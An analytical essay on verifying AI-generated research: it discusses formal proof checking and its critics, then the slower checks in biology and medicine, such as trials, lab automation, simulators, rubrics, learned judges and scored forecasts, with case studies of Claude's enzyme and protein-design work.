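In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read its proof, criticise it and use it. They also predicted that almost no theorem would ever have a fully formal proof, but that prediction has held up poorly. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, gave case studies in which it was practical for authors to formalise their own theorems, and Hales reports that AI formalised large parts of 26 textbooks in 2026. The argument about trust doesn't depend on the prediction. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply it to OpenAI's October release of 722 papers and raise three objections to relying on formal checks.

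One difficulty is specifying exactly what to prove. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. It fails for a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a cubic hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases. DeMillo and Lipton expect formal definitions to contain similar hidden problems, so a machine may prove a trivial or irrelevant version of a conjecture.

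This is the strongest of the three objections for new or obscure problems, and the 38 papers whose code didn't state the main theorem show that people have to check what the code states. It is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had written and corrected the formal statement before anyone had a proof. There are also ways to test a definition. Fukui describes how Sutherland connected the result to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic that don't mention zeros of the zeta function. Those connections would be unlikely to hold if the formal definition were wrong.

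They also object that trusting a checker leads to a regress. Someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton recount that in the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and that nanoda accepted it too. Since nanoda was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, its agreement with Lean's kernel is weaker evidence than it might seem.

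This is why it matters that con-leche and con-ron come with proofs of their own correctness. People still have to trust set theory, whatever checked those proofs, and the computers involved. But the checking ends in a few programs that thousands of people can test, which seems better than relying on one referee's reading of a long paper. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, although DeMillo and Lipton include it in their list. They also cite the papers that OpenAI withdrew as evidence of a fragile process. According to Xena, the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code, so they are better evidence for formal checking than against it.

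DeMillo and Lipton add that one false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything, and that the damage would spread to every result built on it. That is true, but rechecking a library takes little effort. After fixing a bug in a checker, its developers can rerun it on the whole library and see which proofs fail, whereas there is no comparable way to recheck a century of journal articles.

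Finally, they question what use a correct proof is if no one can read it. In their view, a proof is valuable because other people can apply its ideas elsewhere, while a certificate provides only a single bit of information.

Knowing only that a result is true can be very useful. Many theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation is true. These theorems establish their conclusions only once we know that the hypothesis they assume is true, although DeMillo and Lipton reply that the theorems themselves are valid either way. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to be both fast and correct only if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a case that Alpöge's proof also covers. Knowing that a result is true can also help people find a better proof, since they no longer have to wonder whether they are attempting something impossible.

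People can also come to understand a proof after it has been checked. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. Within days of the Riemann proof's certification, mathematicians had proposed a joint project to write a human-readable version. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians would find many uses, some practical, for the new ideas in the October papers if they came to understand them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this belief an appeal to authority and a poor substitute for working through an argument oneself.

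DeMillo and Lipton are right that human attention is limited. If each of the 722 papers took as much expert time to referee as a First Proof solution, refereeing them all would take about 1,100 working days. The profession as a whole could do that much work, but only a handful of people may be qualified to judge any one paper, and the next release could be ten times as large.

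## Fields where checking is slow or uncertain

A computer can check a formal proof completely, but finding out whether a new drug works requires giving it to patients and waiting for the results. In fields like this, extra guesses help much less, because each round can't begin until the results of the last one are in.

### How many rounds fit in a year

A project that runs its checks one after another can go through about 31 million cycles of guessing and checking in a year if each check takes one second, but only two if each check is a six-month trial.

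Running trials in parallel solves part of the problem. A thousand simultaneous six-month trials produce 2,000 results a year, and best-of-n works just as well when they arrive in two batches. Search and training benefit less because each round builds on the one before. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator gets each step right one time in ten, and a reliable test can judge each step. Testing one candidate at a time takes 100 tests on average, which is under two minutes at a second each and 50 years at six months each. Testing 51 candidates at once for every step gives a 95 percent chance of finishing in ten rounds, or five years. This takes up to 510 tests instead of an average of 100, and spending more on parallel tests can't reduce the number of rounds below ten.

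Laboratory robots can shorten the rounds themselves. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes a system in which machine learning picks enzyme variants and robots make and measure them. The system completed four rounds in four weeks, or about 50 a year at that pace, and made one enzyme 26 times as active at neutral pH. But it needs a property that a machine can measure quickly. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that laboratories can automate some chemistry experiments, but that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

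### Cost, noise and disagreement

Suppose a laboratory test costs $1,000 and guesses are free. A success costs $1 billion on average if one guess in a million is right, but only $4,000 if one in four is. When tests are expensive, improving the generator matters far more than sampling it more often. This may partly explain why, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields that already have a lot of good data, such as structural biology.

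Many tests are also noisy. A trial of a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 50 to 55 percent needs about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual threshold of statistical significance. At that threshold, a worthless treatment would look better 2.5 percent of the time. If one candidate in 1,000 works, testing 1,000 of them would take about three million patients, and about 31 worthless treatments would pass for every good one. Repeating the trial on the treatments that passed would remove most of the worthless ones, but that takes another six months.

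More measurements don't help if people disagree about what they want. Suppose three reviewers rank three research papers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting doesn't identify a best paper. This is a practical problem for automated science. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, a group of AI agents developed three studies of human cognition and wrote a full manuscript on each. The researchers had no objective test of the manuscripts' quality, so they asked experts to review them.

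### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude agents to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave them a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

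No program can test whether a stretch of DNA is interesting, so the agents in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* had to judge this themselves. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary software sorts sequences by features people chose in advance, so it misses oddities they didn't think of. One agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, it worked out how many repeats there were, looked for similar systems and checked whether anyone had already published on them.

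Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a similar row of repeats holds the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

| Question | What the check takes | Answer so far |
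|---|---|---|
| Do the enzyme gene, partner gene and repeats occur together? | A computer search of DNA sequences | Yes |
| Does the phage make RNA from the repeats? | Laboratory tests and published measurements | Yes, as distinct short RNAs |
| Is the enzyme active, and does it work on those RNAs? | Laboratory experiments | Unknown |
| What does the system do? | Laboratory experiments | Unknown |
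| Can it edit genes? | Laboratory experiments | No evidence that it can |

The published measurements came from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNA from the repeats made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA, which suggests that the repeats do something but doesn't show what. The agents found the pattern in less than a day, but nobody knows how long it will take to work out its purpose.

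Whether the finding was new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says unpublished work he had kept in a private Claude account describes essentially the same thing. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but suspects the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' direction as only high-level. The company also says it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. Outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work, and the agent's literature search could only have covered work available to it.

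### More hypotheses than anyone can test

The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, it returned five ranked explanations within two days, with the team's own ranked first. Penadés could recognise it immediately because his laboratory had already done the work. A team that hadn't would have needed years of experiments to test the five plausible explanations.

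Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found signs that this is becoming common. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck shifts to later ones, such as experiments and validation.

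Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. He told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that checking a model's output in physical fields often means running the experiment.

The survey shows what scientists experience and believe, but not whether AI caused the change, because it had no comparison group without AI and people often misjudge how much time they save. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. They also didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that most are worth considering, but a backlog could also grow because AI makes it easy to write down mediocre ideas.

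Usage records avoid some of these problems. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of their requests. Such records show what people did, but not whether it led to a discovery. In the same study, 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but their optimism is weak evidence that it will.

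A larger backlog of hypotheses is useful if a laboratory can tell which ones to test first. To do that, it needs a check that is faster than the experiment and gives some evidence of how the experiment will turn out.

### Simulators

A simulator calculates what should happen according to a model of the physical world. It can check millions of candidates, but it measures only whether they succeed in the model. For example, a docking score estimates how well a molecule fits a viral protein, but *Virology-aware artificial intelligence for respiratory antiviral discovery* warns that a high score doesn't show that the molecule stops the virus.

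Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) measures how often protein designs that look good on the computer fail in the laboratory. Claude used specialised models to design small proteins meant to bind to 15 target proteins, and chose the most promising candidates by computer screening. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of them, and only 354, or 27 percent, bound to their targets.

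This was still a very good result, since 10 to 15 percent is typical. At 27 percent, a laboratory tests about four designs for each success, compared with seven to ten at the usual rate. For one target, Claude's top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner of an earlier competition with 245 entries. Laboratory tests take weeks, but the generator was good enough that one round was enough to beat the best human entry.

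The simulator's reliability varied between targets, with hit rates from 90 percent down to zero. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein had confirmed binding. A laboratory working on a new target cannot know its hit rate in advance. Measured binding is also a substitute for what patients need, because a protein that binds well may still be unsafe or fail to treat the disease.

The simulator's errors remain when an AI agent uses it. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* points out that an agent inherits the limitations of every tool it uses, and that a fluent explanation can't make up for a badly calibrated model of toxicity.

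### Rubrics and learned judges

A rubric breaks quality down into specific items that are easier to judge than the whole. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers in 5,000 health conversations against more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians. A typical criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubrics of this kind to train a model that did better on HealthBench than one trained on a single overall rating.

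This shows that rubrics can be a useful training signal, but HealthBench scores are also based on rubrics, so a model could score higher without making patients any healthier. A rubric covers only what its writers thought to list, so an answer can get full marks despite a serious mistake that nobody anticipated. This is a bigger problem at the limit of human ability, where the best answer may be good for a reason that no rubric writer has thought of.

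Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help scientists choose experiments by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but which experiment comes first depends on how the scores are weighted. Suppose a safe hypothesis scores 9 for feasibility and 3 for value, while a bold one scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, the safe one wins by 6 to 5.5. If value counts for 70 percent, the bold one wins by 6.5 to 4.8. No measurement can establish which weights are right. Scientists may already be leaning toward safer projects, as about half of those surveyed said AI encouraged such projects in their own work.

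A learned judge doesn't need a list, because it learns from examples of work that people have rated. It predicts how those people would rate new work. This can be very useful when their ratings are good, as with the verifier that DeepSeek trained on mathematicians' scores of proofs. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is valid once someone points out a flaw. When reviewers disagree about which research matters, their ratings give the judge a much less definite target.

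Learned judges are also vulnerable to over-optimisation and to errors they share with the generator. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, the economist Christian Catalini warns that shared errors create a false sense of confidence. These weaknesses are less dangerous if a laboratory tests the judge's top choices, because its ranking then only determines what gets tested first.

### Forecasts scored later

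A system can also predict the result of an experiment and receive a score when the result is known. The Brier score is a common way to do this. If the forecaster gives an event probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the lowest penalty on average. For example, if q is 70 percent, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent and 0.25 for a forecast of 90 percent. Unlike a learned judge's score, this score depends on what happened rather than on what reviewers found convincing.

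Some early results were promising. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81 percent of the time and the experts 63 percent. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions whose outcomes were already known. It matched the accuracy of o1, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, and its probabilities were better calibrated.

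Training a model on past forecasting questions avoids the wait for outcomes, but the model may have already read the answers or texts that hint at them. A new forecast about how patients will be doing in ten years still takes ten years to score.

Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee good research. An experiment with an obvious result is easy to forecast but teaches nobody anything. And if a laboratory tests only the ideas that a forecaster rates highly, it will never find out which rejected ideas would have worked. Testing some low-rated ideas would help, but each test takes a slot that a more promising idea could have had.

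### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

These substitutes would matter less if models could learn good judgement from mathematics and code and apply it in fields where checking is slow. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* instead predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both views in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 open models given extra training in reasoning, and most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. Whether training on checkable problems helps with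 other tasks therefore seems to depend heavily on the training method.

How much a model gains from training on other subjects may also depend on what it already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on six kinds of problem. Training on other subjects easily improved the models at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from. The models needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. If that pattern holds more widely, training on other subjects will help least in fields with little written material, such as new areas of science.

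Skills learned on checkable problems can fail to carry over even to closely related tasks. DeepSeek's models, for example, learned to get final answers right but often missed the flaws in their own proofs. By 2026, OpenAI's agents could apparently judge unfinished arguments well enough to solve a Millennium problem. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that judgement carried over from checkable problems and how much came from training on proofs that people or other models had graded.

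Researchers can measure whether skill carries over to a second task only if they can score that task. The tasks in the studies by Huan and Cheng all have answers that are fairly easy to mark. Researchers can still train a model on tasks that are quick to check and test it on tasks that are slow to check.

The protein results come close to this. Anthropic gave Claude no laboratory feedback during the design work, yet its designs did better than usual in the laboratory, which fits the idea that general skill in coding and planning carries over to biology. But Claude relied on specialised design models for much of the work, its prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of guidance on protein design, and Anthropic hasn't said how much biology was in its training. General ability also didn't predict every result. Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, a difficult protein involved in inflammation, while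 the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

A cleaner experiment would compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they had extra training on mathematics and code. Both would design proteins with the same tools, and a laboratory would test the designs without knowing which copy made them. If the true hit rates were 20 and 30 percent, about 290 designs from each copy would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than half the laboratory tests Anthropic's campaign used.
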